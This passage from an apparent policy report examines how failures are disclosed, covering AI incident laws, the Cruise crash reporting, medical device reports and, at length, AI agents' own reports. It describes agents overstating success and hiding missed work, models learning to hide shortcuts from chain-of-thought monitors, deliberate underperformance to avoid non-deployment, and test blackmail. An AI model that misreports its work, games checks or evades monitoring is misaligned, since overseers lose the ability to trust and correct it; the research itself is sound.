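It is also unclear whether the EU rules required a report. As The Next Web points out, thousands of posts on a dormant website do not clearly count as a cybersecurity breach or a serious harm. The AI Act mainly applies to models that companies offer on the European market, so it may not cover an internal research model.

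Under California's SB 53, the closest category is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This category does not require an injury, and the agents on the wiki discussed how to hide what they were doing. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Notes about cheating on tests would rarely suggest a danger on the scale the law requires. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events".

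The false police tip and the invented login would probably fall outside all three rules, because nobody acted on the tip and the login damaged nothing. If the model had used the same password to delete medical records, the developer might have had to report it within days. The model's behavior would be almost the same in both cases, but the harm depends on which database it happened to be able to reach.

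Laws written this way are practical because a regulator can more easily check whether someone died or a hospital lost its records than whether a model's behavior was worrying. If developers had to report every shortcut a model took in training, they could send thousands of trivial cases a month, and officials might overlook the serious ones. A legislature could still require developers to summarize harmless failures every few months and to promptly report a few specified behaviors, such as leaving an isolated test environment or hiding evidence. Both behaviors occurred in the 2026 incidents, and reporting them would not require measuring harm.

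Another weakness of the deadlines is that they generally start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Even if the law had covered the case, no such deadline would have applied during the 72 days before Anthropic found the police tip. A developer that rarely searches its logs therefore has fewer deadlines to meet than one that searches them every week, so the law can discourage searching unless it also requires adequate monitoring.

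### How hostile reactions affect disclosure

Developers often complain that the public punishes them for honesty, and the reaction to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a good example. Anthropic published a 120-page safety report soon after launching the model. The report described tests in which the model resorted to blackmail, and others in which it alerted the authorities to users' unethical conduct.

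Headlines focused on the most alarming results. VentureBeat collected furious reactions from people in the industry, one of whom wrote that he would never give the model access to his computer. Fortune (2025) asked whether such a backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. These critics were reacting to the model's behavior, since Anthropic had hidden nothing and published promptly. Yet a competitor that had run the same tests and published nothing would have avoided the criticism.

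By contrast, much of the coverage of the wiki concerned OpenAI's silence, and the headline of Nolan's article included the complaint that the company had "stayed quiet about it for weeks". If OpenAI had announced the incident in August, it would still have faced embarrassing stories, but not ones about its silence. The Philadelphia police objected to both the delay and the tip itself.

The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, and that California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. OpenAI had announced its role in the attack within about a day of making the connection, so slow disclosure was not the main issue. The states had good reason to investigate a break-in at another company, but an executive at a different developer could still conclude that admitting a serious failure quickly offers little protection.

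Whether criticism of delay encourages a developer to disclose a failure depends on when the developer hears it. Suppose the developer would suffer 10 units of harm if someone else exposed the failure, and would gain nothing by disclosing it. It would then disclose only if the chance of exposure times 10 were greater than the harm from disclosing.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing now | It discloses if the chance of exposure is above |
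|---|---|---|
| The company has just noticed the failure | 5 | 50% |
| It noticed two months ago, and critics are somewhat harsher about late admissions | 7 | 70% |
| It noticed two months ago, and critics treat a late admission like a cover-up | 10 | Never |

A company that expects worse consequences the longer it waits has a reason to disclose at once. But if it has already waited, harsh criticism of late admissions gives it a reason to keep waiting. Critics can avoid this by treating a late admission as worse than a prompt one but clearly better than exposure by someone else. Researchers who search for hidden failures, as Von Arx and Slade Byrd did, encourage disclosure at every stage by raising the chance of exposure.

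Critics should also separate the time a company took to notice a failure from the time it then kept quiet. If they count from the day of the failure, a company that searches its old logs and finds something embarrassing looks worse the further back it searches. The police still had a legitimate complaint about how long detection took. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have misdirected a murder investigation for ten weeks before anyone at Anthropic noticed. A regulator could address this by asking every developer, including those that have never disclosed a failure, how quickly it reviews what its models do on real websites.

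No good study has examined whether hostile coverage makes AI developers disclose less. Anthropic kept publishing alarming test results after the backlash of 2025, and OpenAI released its framework 12 days after Reuters exposed the wiki incident, so criticism has not silenced either company and may have pushed OpenAI toward more openness. But outsiders can only count what companies disclose, so they would miss a developer that read the headlines about Claude Opus 4 and left a similar result out of its own safety report.

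## What organizations that use AI report

An organization's managers may not know that an employee used AI. When they do know, the fault may lie with the vendor that supplied the model, and the vendor may never hear about it.

Suppose an analyst at an insurance company asks a chatbot to summarize a customer's file. The chatbot invents an earlier claim, and the analyst rejects the customer because of it. If she notices the mistake, she can reverse the decision and say she misread the file. Her manager then believes the error was hers, and nobody else at the company or the vendor learns that the chatbot invented the claim.

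### How many employees hide their use of AI

The largest survey on this question is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The researchers asked those who used AI at work how often they had "avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" or "presented AI-generated content as your own", and found that 57 percent had hidden their use in such ways.

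They also found that 56 percent said they had made mistakes in their work due to AI. Both figures include people who answered "rarely". For mistakes, 25 percent answered "rarely" and 31 percent said they made them sometimes or more often.

The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues think people may still have understated their behavior. Employees also can't report mistakes they never noticed, and 66 percent had relied on AI output without evaluating it. The researchers did not ask whether employees told anyone about their mistakes, so the survey doesn't give a reporting rate. But hiding AI use and making mistakes with AI were both common, and an employee who has hidden her use of a chatbot can't easily report its errors.

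Employees have some reason to hide their use of AI. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments and found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it. The penalty for concealment (C in the earlier calculation) is thus larger than the penalty for admission (R), but an employee may still keep quiet if she thinks she is unlikely to be found out.

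Companies are often unlikely to discover AI failures, because 70 percent of the employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and only 42 percent used tools their employer provided. A company usually has no record of what an employee typed into her own free account. It also has no contract with the vendor for that account, so it has no support line to call when the tool fails.

### How a ban can hide mistakes

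A company that bans AI gives its employees another reason to hide mistakes. An analyst who admits that a chatbot misled her also has to admit that she broke the ban.

In the survey, behavior such as uploading company information to public AI tools was most common where employees said their employer banned generative AI.

| Employer's policy on generative AI, according to employees | Share who had used AI in ways that break policies |
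|---|---|
| Ban | 67% |
| Policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Employee unsure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that outright bans may be ineffective. The figures are weak evidence for that. They cover only people who use AI, so they leave out everyone who obeyed a ban by not using it. A person is also more likely to break a policy where one exists. Companies may impose bans because their staff were already careless, and only 6 percent of employees reported a ban.

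A ban can reduce mistakes and still leave managers knowing less. In this invented example, employees notice all their AI mistakes, and the ban halves the number they make.

| | AI mistakes | Share reported | Reported | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI allowed | 40 | 75% | 30 | 10 |
| AI banned | 20 | 10% | 2 | 18 |

A manager would see reports fall from 30 to 2 and think the ban had almost solved the problem. With so little reporting, the ban would have to prevent nearly three-quarters of the mistakes to leave fewer unreported than the permissive rule would.

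No published study appears to have tested whether bans have this effect. A large company could test this by randomly choosing which departments may use AI if they disclose it, then checking a sample of each department's work for AI errors.

Training may not solve the problem either. In the survey, 63 percent of employees with AI training reported using AI carelessly or inappropriately, compared with 46 percent of those without it. Trained employees were still more likely to report such use after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. They may be better at recognizing this behavior in themselves, or more confident about ignoring the rules.

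### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It had developed the driving system itself, so it could not blame a vendor. Its handling of a collision in October 2023 is unusually well documented because it hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. Cruise filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

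On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

At first, Cruise's managers had only a short video that did not show the car dragging the pedestrian. News stories were blaming the Cruise car for the whole collision, and executives concentrated on proving that the other driver had hit her first. One wrote to a colleague that they were "under siege". At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in the company's incident channel that the car had moved again after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials.

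Cruise planned to play the full video without explaining what it showed. At the meetings with the mayor's office, the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a poor internet connection interfered with the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The video played properly only for the city's transport, police and fire departments, whose officials saw the dragging and asked about it.

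Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but the DMV did not receive it until ten days later. Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended before its car hit the pedestrian, and kept showing that clip after its managers had the full video.

The written reports were incomplete too. NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. Before that morning's meeting with NHTSA, one of the people who had to approve it had realized that the dragging was important, but nobody discussed adding it.

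For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and about the pedestrian in particular. One replied that there was none, but meant only that there was no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took the reply to cover the whole incident and reported no updates. No lawyer reviewed the report. Cruise did not describe the dragging to NHTSA in a written crash report until November, after General Motors urged it to.

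### Whether Cruise meant to hide the dragging

Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise blames poor leadership, a lack of coordination, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. When NHTSA said it would open an investigation, Cruise staff prepared talking points that called such investigations "punitive" and harmful to a company's reputation. People who see a regulator's questions as punishment have a reason not to volunteer information before the regulator asks for it.

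The law firm did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators. Its best evidence against such intent is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the first day. But it found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). That makes the innocent explanation harder to accept, at least for the written report. But a company's admission in a settlement doesn't show what each employee intended, and the paralegal's mistake over the update looks like simple confusion.

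At Cruise, engineers quickly informed senior managers, but the information did not reach the regulators or the person writing the official report. Making it easier for engineers to speak up would not have fixed either problem.

### Penalties for the crash and for the reports

NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise for the incomplete reports. The state utilities commission fined the company $112,500 over allegations that it had covered up the incident, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise also had to pay $500,000 in the criminal case.

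| Consequence | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Recall of 950 driving systems, November 2023 | How the car behaved after the collision |
| Settlement with the pedestrian, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | Her injuries |
| Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits in California, October 2023 | Both: the DMV judged the cars unsafe and said Cruise had withheld information |
| Fines totaling about $2.1 million | What Cruise told, or failed to tell, regulators |

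All of the fines were for poor disclosure, not the crash itself. This gives companies a reason to be honest, because they can avoid such fines by reporting a crash fully. Prosecutors also agreed to drop the criminal case if Cruise met their conditions for three years, partly because it had cooperated and published the law firm's findings.

The suspension probably mattered more to Cruise than the fines, but it is harder to interpret. Executives at other companies can't tell whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had described the dragging on the first day. If they believe the DMV would have suspended the permits anyway, the case gives them less reason to be candid.

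Eleven employees involved in the briefings left the company, and Cruise later cut its workforce by 24 percent. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The people who lost their jobs included some who had mishandled the disclosure and many who had no part in it.

### What makers of automated vehicles must report now

NHTSA has since relaxed its deadlines. Its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), describes the current rule, which applies to the manufacturers and operators the agency has named. The rule covers driverless systems, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises.

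| Type of crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days |
| A driverless vehicle's crash in which a tow truck removes a vehicle | 5 days |
| A driverless vehicle's less serious crash, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the vehicle struck something | The 15th of the next month |

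In 2023, the first report was due within one day. A longer deadline would not have solved Cruise's problem, since its staff knew before filing the first report that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and they still left this out of the second.

The rule leaves companies little room to decide that an event doesn't count. A crash is any physical impact that allegedly causes damage or injury, and the reporting period starts when a company receives information about the crash from any source, even if unverified. AI developers have no equally simple test for whether a model has misbehaved.

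Companies do not have to report near misses. Some commenters wanted to change that, but NHTSA replied that it would increase the burden on industry. The agency may be missing useful warnings as a result. When it closed its investigation of Cruise, it noted that the company had identified 1,113 reports involving conflicts with pedestrians, five of which were collisions. Many of the other conflicts may have been trivial, but a rule limited to crashes would not require a company to report any of them. NHTSA plans to turn its reporting order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask that near misses be included.

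### How failures of medical AI reach the regulator

Hospitals usually don't develop the AI they use, and a report may have to pass through both the hospital and the developer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices, including AI software that it regulates as a device, in a public database called MAUDE. If a device may have caused a death, the hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If a device may have caused a serious injury, the hospital must normally report it to the manufacturer. Manufacturers then have 30 days to report to the FDA any deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again.

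Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. A manufacturer may therefore never hear of a near miss, and its own duty to report begins only when it learns of the event.

The reports that do arrive often lack basic information. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that about 25 percent described problems that might involve the AI, and that another 34.5 percent did not contain enough information to tell.

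*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports in the FDA's MAUDE database on about 950 AI devices and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The other products may be safe, or rarely used, or their failures may be hard to notice. MAUDE doesn't record how often hospitals use a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Babic and colleagues also point out that the database is poorly suited to problems specific to AI, such as a model that becomes less accurate as a hospital's patients change.

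A decline in an AI system's accuracy may produce no single event to report. If the software misses a tumor on one scan, the doctor may miss it too, and the patient may learn of it a year later. The hospital would have to compare many old scans with later diagnoses to discover the decline.

### Blaming the clinician or the tool

Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analyzed 266 safety events involving AI devices in MAUDE. They classified 93 percent as problems with the device and 7 percent as problems with how people used it. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82 percent of the events. Use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to harm a patient.

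These percentages describe the reports, which may differ from what happens in hospitals. Manufacturers file most reports in MAUDE, and they can detect a broken scanner more easily than they can detect that a doctor trusted a wrong answer. The doctor may also prefer not to report the error, because if she says the software missed a tumor, she usually has to admit that she missed it too.

Clinicians also have a legal reason to worry, because American courts generally hold them responsible for the final decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

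AI can also make a doctor's mistake look worse. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked members of the public to judge an imaginary lawsuit over a missed brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56 percent sided with the patient, compared with 73 percent when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A radiologist who overrules the software therefore has a reason to want its advice left unrecorded, although the hospital and vendor would need that record to learn from the case.

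### Why a vendor may never hear of a failure

A deployer's lawyers may also worry about reporting faults to the vendor. A written complaint proves that the deployer knew about the fault, so if someone is later hurt, the victim's lawyer can ask why the deployer kept using the tool. US law reduces this risk for hospitals by keeping their required device reports out of private lawsuits, unless the person reporting knew the information was false. An informal email to a vendor about a harmless malfunction isn't as clearly protected.

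Contracts can encourage or discourage customers from reporting failures to the vendor. If the vendor has to fix faults or pay for damage only when the customer notifies it promptly, the customer has a reason to report. The customer gains much less from reporting if the contract makes it responsible for checking all output and limits what the vendor must pay. Under that kind of contract, the insurance company in the example could have its analysts check every summary instead of telling the vendor about the invented claim.

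*Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (Koppel and Kreda, 2009) describes contracts that made clinicians and hospitals responsible for errors caused by faulty software, even when the vendor knew about the fault. Other contracts stopped hospitals from sharing screenshots of dangerous screens. In 2020 the US health department barred developers of certified health-records software from restricting most communication about safety problems. No similar general rule protects companies that buy chatbots.

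It can also be unclear whose fault a failure is. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that organizations that adapt a general model can introduce new risks or weaken its safety features. An organization that has changed a model may hesitate to complain, because the vendor could find that the change caused the problem.

Even a deployer with nothing to fear from reporting a fault may not report it. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same tool, and fixing a fault would be worth 2 units to each of them, or 100 in total. If reporting the fault costs a hospital 3 units in staff time and legal review, the hospital that reports it loses 1, so each waits for another to do it. The vendor could change this by making a report cost less than 2, for example with a button that removes patients' names from the relevant record and sends it.

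Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring reports only for narrowly defined, severe events at first, with voluntary reports for the rest. They want to keep costs low and avoid flooding officials with poor information. Voluntary reporting of harmless failures would still depend on deployers seeing some benefit in it. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider immediately of a serious incident, but the chatbot's invented claim would probably not qualify.

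Deployers may also doubt that a vendor will respond. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that when companies acknowledge an AI failure, they respond more substantially to organizations they have harmed than to individual users, for example with a formal investigation instead of a blog post. If someone tells a hospital group about a problem, its complaint to the vendor may therefore get a more substantial response than one from the patient or analyst who first noticed it.

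## When the AI model reports on its own failures

Employees increasingly learn what an AI did from the AI's own account. AI agents now carry out much of the work inside AI companies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that agents have automated some parts of AI research at the company, though humans remain involved. An agent usually writes a summary when it finishes a long task, and developers rarely follow every step it took. In the invented case, the agent that repaired the data pipeline could have ended with "Pipeline repaired, all tests pass." That would be true, but an engineer who read only the summary would not learn about the password.

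### How accurate agents' summaries are

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records. They found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

In one study, 69 percent of the 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported overstated success. In one case, a user reported that a database was missing some tables. The agent changed the code and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent didn't find that its new code was discarding every command to the database until the user challenged it.

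Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues ran a controlled test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked twelve models to review sets of files and used the logs to see which files each one had read. A file counted as read if the model had read even one distinctive line of it. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 80 percent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose the files it had missed.

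The agents disclosed about one in five incomplete reviews, ranging from 4 percent for GPT-5.6-luna to 41 percent for Claude Opus 5. An agent that didn't disclose a gap may have lost track of what it had read and never noticed. Smyth and colleagues avoided the question of intent by comparing each report with the log. Agents that made false claims missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

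Newer models may behave better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a model that cheats less could still describe its remaining failures badly. *You do not answer to corporations or governments* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that some of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September involved models that hid errors.

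### How a penalty can change the report and not the conduct

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Sometimes a shortcut scores well, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training usually scores only the final answer, so the reasoning may show an intent to misbehave that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

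A developer might be tempted to penalize the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. These invented scores show what could go wrong.

| What the model does | No penalty | 8 points off for mentioning a shortcut | 8 points off for every shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Takes a shortcut and does not mention it | 10 | 10 | 2 |

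The developer wants the honest attempt to score highest. If it penalizes the model for mentioning a shortcut, a shortcut the model doesn't mention still scores 10, however large the penalty is. Penalizing every shortcut works only if the developer can detect shortcuts without relying on the model's reasoning. Otherwise, the developer will penalize only the shortcuts the model mentions.

Some attempts happen to leave the shortcut out of the reasoning. These attempts score higher, so training makes them more common, even if the model never decides to hide anything.

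In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for reasoning that revealed an intent to cheat, and it learned to keep cheating without revealing the intent. The blogger thezvi concluded from this problem that developers should train a model only on its output, and never on the reasoning or the methods they use to check it, a general rule that Long quotes in *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*.

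### Google's accidental penalty

Google broke this rule by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and did not contribute to any model in Google's products. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report.

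| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that are associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought it was improving, but it was probably taking more shortcuts than before. Executives at the hypothetical Lab A could have made the same mistake after the lab punished someone for a report.

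The number of shortcuts the model took openly probably fell by much less than 61 percent, judging from the other two figures. If the 26 percent rise is a rise in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 the model took early in training, it took 126 late in training. It would have mentioned about 89 of them early on and 80 later, a fall of only 10 percent, while the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. The model therefore probably wrote less about each shortcut, as well as leaving more of them out entirely.

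Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, so that it could not affect the score. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. It does not establish that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since ordinary reinforcement learning can also make shortcuts more common.

The figures also don't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. It left out about one shortcut in nine even at the start. The model's written reasoning remained useful, because it still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end. This was one small run that Google analyzed afterwards, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a leading model.

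Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. But avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep the reasoning honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an experiment with a common penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its earlier version. The penalty did not target mentions of shortcuts, yet models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described solving the problem properly.

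Written reasoning will probably become a weaker record in any case. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from indirect measures that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are already weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected. The decline may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar took three models whose reasoning had become less informative and made all three easier to monitor by rewarding reasoning that revealed more about their answers.

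### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes the opposite approach, which rewards a model for admitting failures. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

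A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the score for the main answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can report itself.

The grader that scores a model's confession usually has no independent record of what the model did, so the model could in principle learn to lie convincingly. Barak and colleagues expect honest confessions to score better because they are easier to produce than convincing lies. In their example, a model facing a hard programming problem has a 10 percent chance of solving it and a 50 percent chance of fooling the task grader with a cheat, so training favors cheating. A false denial might also fool the confession grader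 half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated. If the confession grader accepts that explanation more than half the time, training favors admitting the cheat.

OpenAI tested this by using a weak grader for both outputs. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader counted words badly, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. Its answers fooled the grader more often as training went on, yet its confessions became more accurate. By the end, they reported nearly every failure to follow the instructions.

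Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and did not confess an average of 4.4 percent of the time. That appears to be a share of all runs, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If it had broken its instructions in 40 percent of runs, for example, it would have failed to confess 11 percent of its violations.

OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deception, but less reassuring about AI failures in general, because many of them begin with a misunderstanding. For example, a confession from the Claude models that broke into real systems could have repeated their biased reading of the evidence.

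### What the follow-up found

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues reported further results from a somewhat improved version of the training. It made the model much more likely to state plainly that it had failed to meet an objective when it had misbehaved, but its confessions changed little when it had behaved well.

Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit. An investigator would learn what the model did but miss its motive, which is the more worrying part.

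The researchers also gave an automated monitor the model's confession, its written reasoning or both. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Some of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which confessions are not designed to reveal because they report broken instructions.

Confessions may also miss problems nobody thought to ask about. In the invented case, nobody had told the model not to use passwords it found. The model would confess to the login only if it treated staying within its permissions as an unstated instruction.

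A related experiment suggests that this kind of honesty can carry over to new situations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave the original and trained models secret goals, with instructions to keep them confidential. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret goal, while the trained model nearly always admitted it and rarely claimed to have one when it did not. The training did not significantly change how well the model carried out the secret goals.

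Li and colleagues put the secret goals in the model's instructions, so the model only had to reveal something it had been told. A goal that emerged during training might be harder for it to identify. But there is some evidence that models can describe such changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that became more harmful through training described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training corrected their behavior. The study recommends using these self-descriptions alongside tests of behavior.

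OpenAI describes its work on confessions as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data. It also acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior but do not prevent it.

### How far the comparison with people goes

People and models can both be penalized for reporting a failure instead of for the failure itself. In the earlier calculation, penalizing a model's written reasoning raises R, the penalty for reporting, while confession training removes R and adds a reward for honesty.

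But a penalty affects an engineer and a model differently. An engineer may keep quiet because her company dismissed a colleague, even if it has never punished her. In the Google run, the change came from scoring the model's own attempts. No comparable research shows that a model reports less because it fears dismissal, wants to protect a colleague or worries about its reputation. A model can write sentences that sound frightened or loyal because it learned from human writing, but this does not show that fear or loyalty affects its reports.

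Findings about error climate therefore cannot be used to predict how a model will report its failures. Publicly thanking an engineer may encourage the rest of the team to speak up, but thanking a model has no established effect of this kind. To make a model's reports more accurate, a developer has to change the scoring and then test whether the reports have improved.

An engineer who leaves something out of a report may know what happened and choose not to mention it. An omission from a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of such a choice. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, found that models generally had little ability to control their written reasoning when instructed to. Training can still change what the reasoning contains, as it did at Google, so an omission may result from training rather than a decision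 to conceal.

Confession training is more lenient than a just culture, because a model that confesses keeps its reward even for deliberate cheating. Training may therefore continue to reinforce the cheating. A developer could lower the score for the main answer when the model confesses, but that would penalize the model for admitting a failure. Reporting systems for people face a similar conflict when organizations use the same reports for learning and punishment. The developer can avoid this conflict by using confessions to find and repair the faulty tests that reward cheating.

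Researchers can study the effect of penalties more easily in models than in companies. They can train two copies of a model, penalize only one and compare them, whereas most companies refused to take part in experiments on error climate. The results may soon be outdated, though, because developers replace their models every few months.

An engineer can't report a failure that an agent left out of its summary unless she finds it some other way, even if her organization has an excellent error climate. One way to find it is to have software compare the summary with the log. Yang and colleagues built such a detector using GPT-6 Astra and tested it on 419 reports. The detector scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to accurate and inaccurate reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

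## Ways to respond that keep people reporting

Software that compares an agent's summary with its log can find some unreported failures but will miss others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. Organizations therefore still need people to come forward. Hospitals, aviation authorities and software companies have developed several responses that encourage people to report failures, though all of them leave some people or some conduct unprotected.

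### Error, risky habit and recklessness

Reason called for a just culture, which protects people who report honest mistakes and keeps discipline for reckless or deliberate acts. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), he objects that "no-blame" policies failed to confront people who knowingly and repeatedly did dangerous things, and did not properly separate culpable acts from blameless ones. If most lapses are blameless, as he estimates, a company can stop punishing those and still discipline the worst conduct.

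Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, helps hospital executives decide when to discipline staff by distinguishing human error, negligence (missing a risk one should have noticed), recklessness (consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk) and knowing violation of a rule. A single event can involve more than one of these.

In one of his examples, a hospital requires the phlebotomist, who draws patients' blood, to label the tubes at the bedside. A patient complains about the bright lights, so the phlebotomist turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station. There she mistakenly puts the patient's name on someone else's blood, and the patient later has a bad reaction to a transfusion. In another example, two people must check each unit of blood before it leaves the laboratory. A technologist who dislikes the only supervisor available skips the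 second check and forges an absent colleague's initials, but the blood is correct and nobody is hurt.

Marx considers the technologist reckless. The phlebotomist also broke a rule knowingly, but she saw no serious risk in it. In a 2007 interview with AHRQ, Marx called shortcuts that increase risk "at-risk behavior" and placed them between human error and recklessness. How each woman was treated would depend heavily on her employer's disciplinary policy.

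| What discipline depends on | Phlebotomist | Technologist | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Punished | Not punished | Much depends on luck |
| Knowingly breaking a rule | Punished | Punished | Staff hide common shortcuts |
| Consciously taking a serious risk | Not punished | Punished | Someone has to judge what she knew |

A Texas hospital once scored nurses' medication errors with heavy weight on the outcome. A harmless error added 5 points for its outcome, a fatal one added 70, and a nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job. Marx points out that a careful nurse could therefore be fired for one fatal mistake, while a nurse who worked drunk but harmed nobody could stay.

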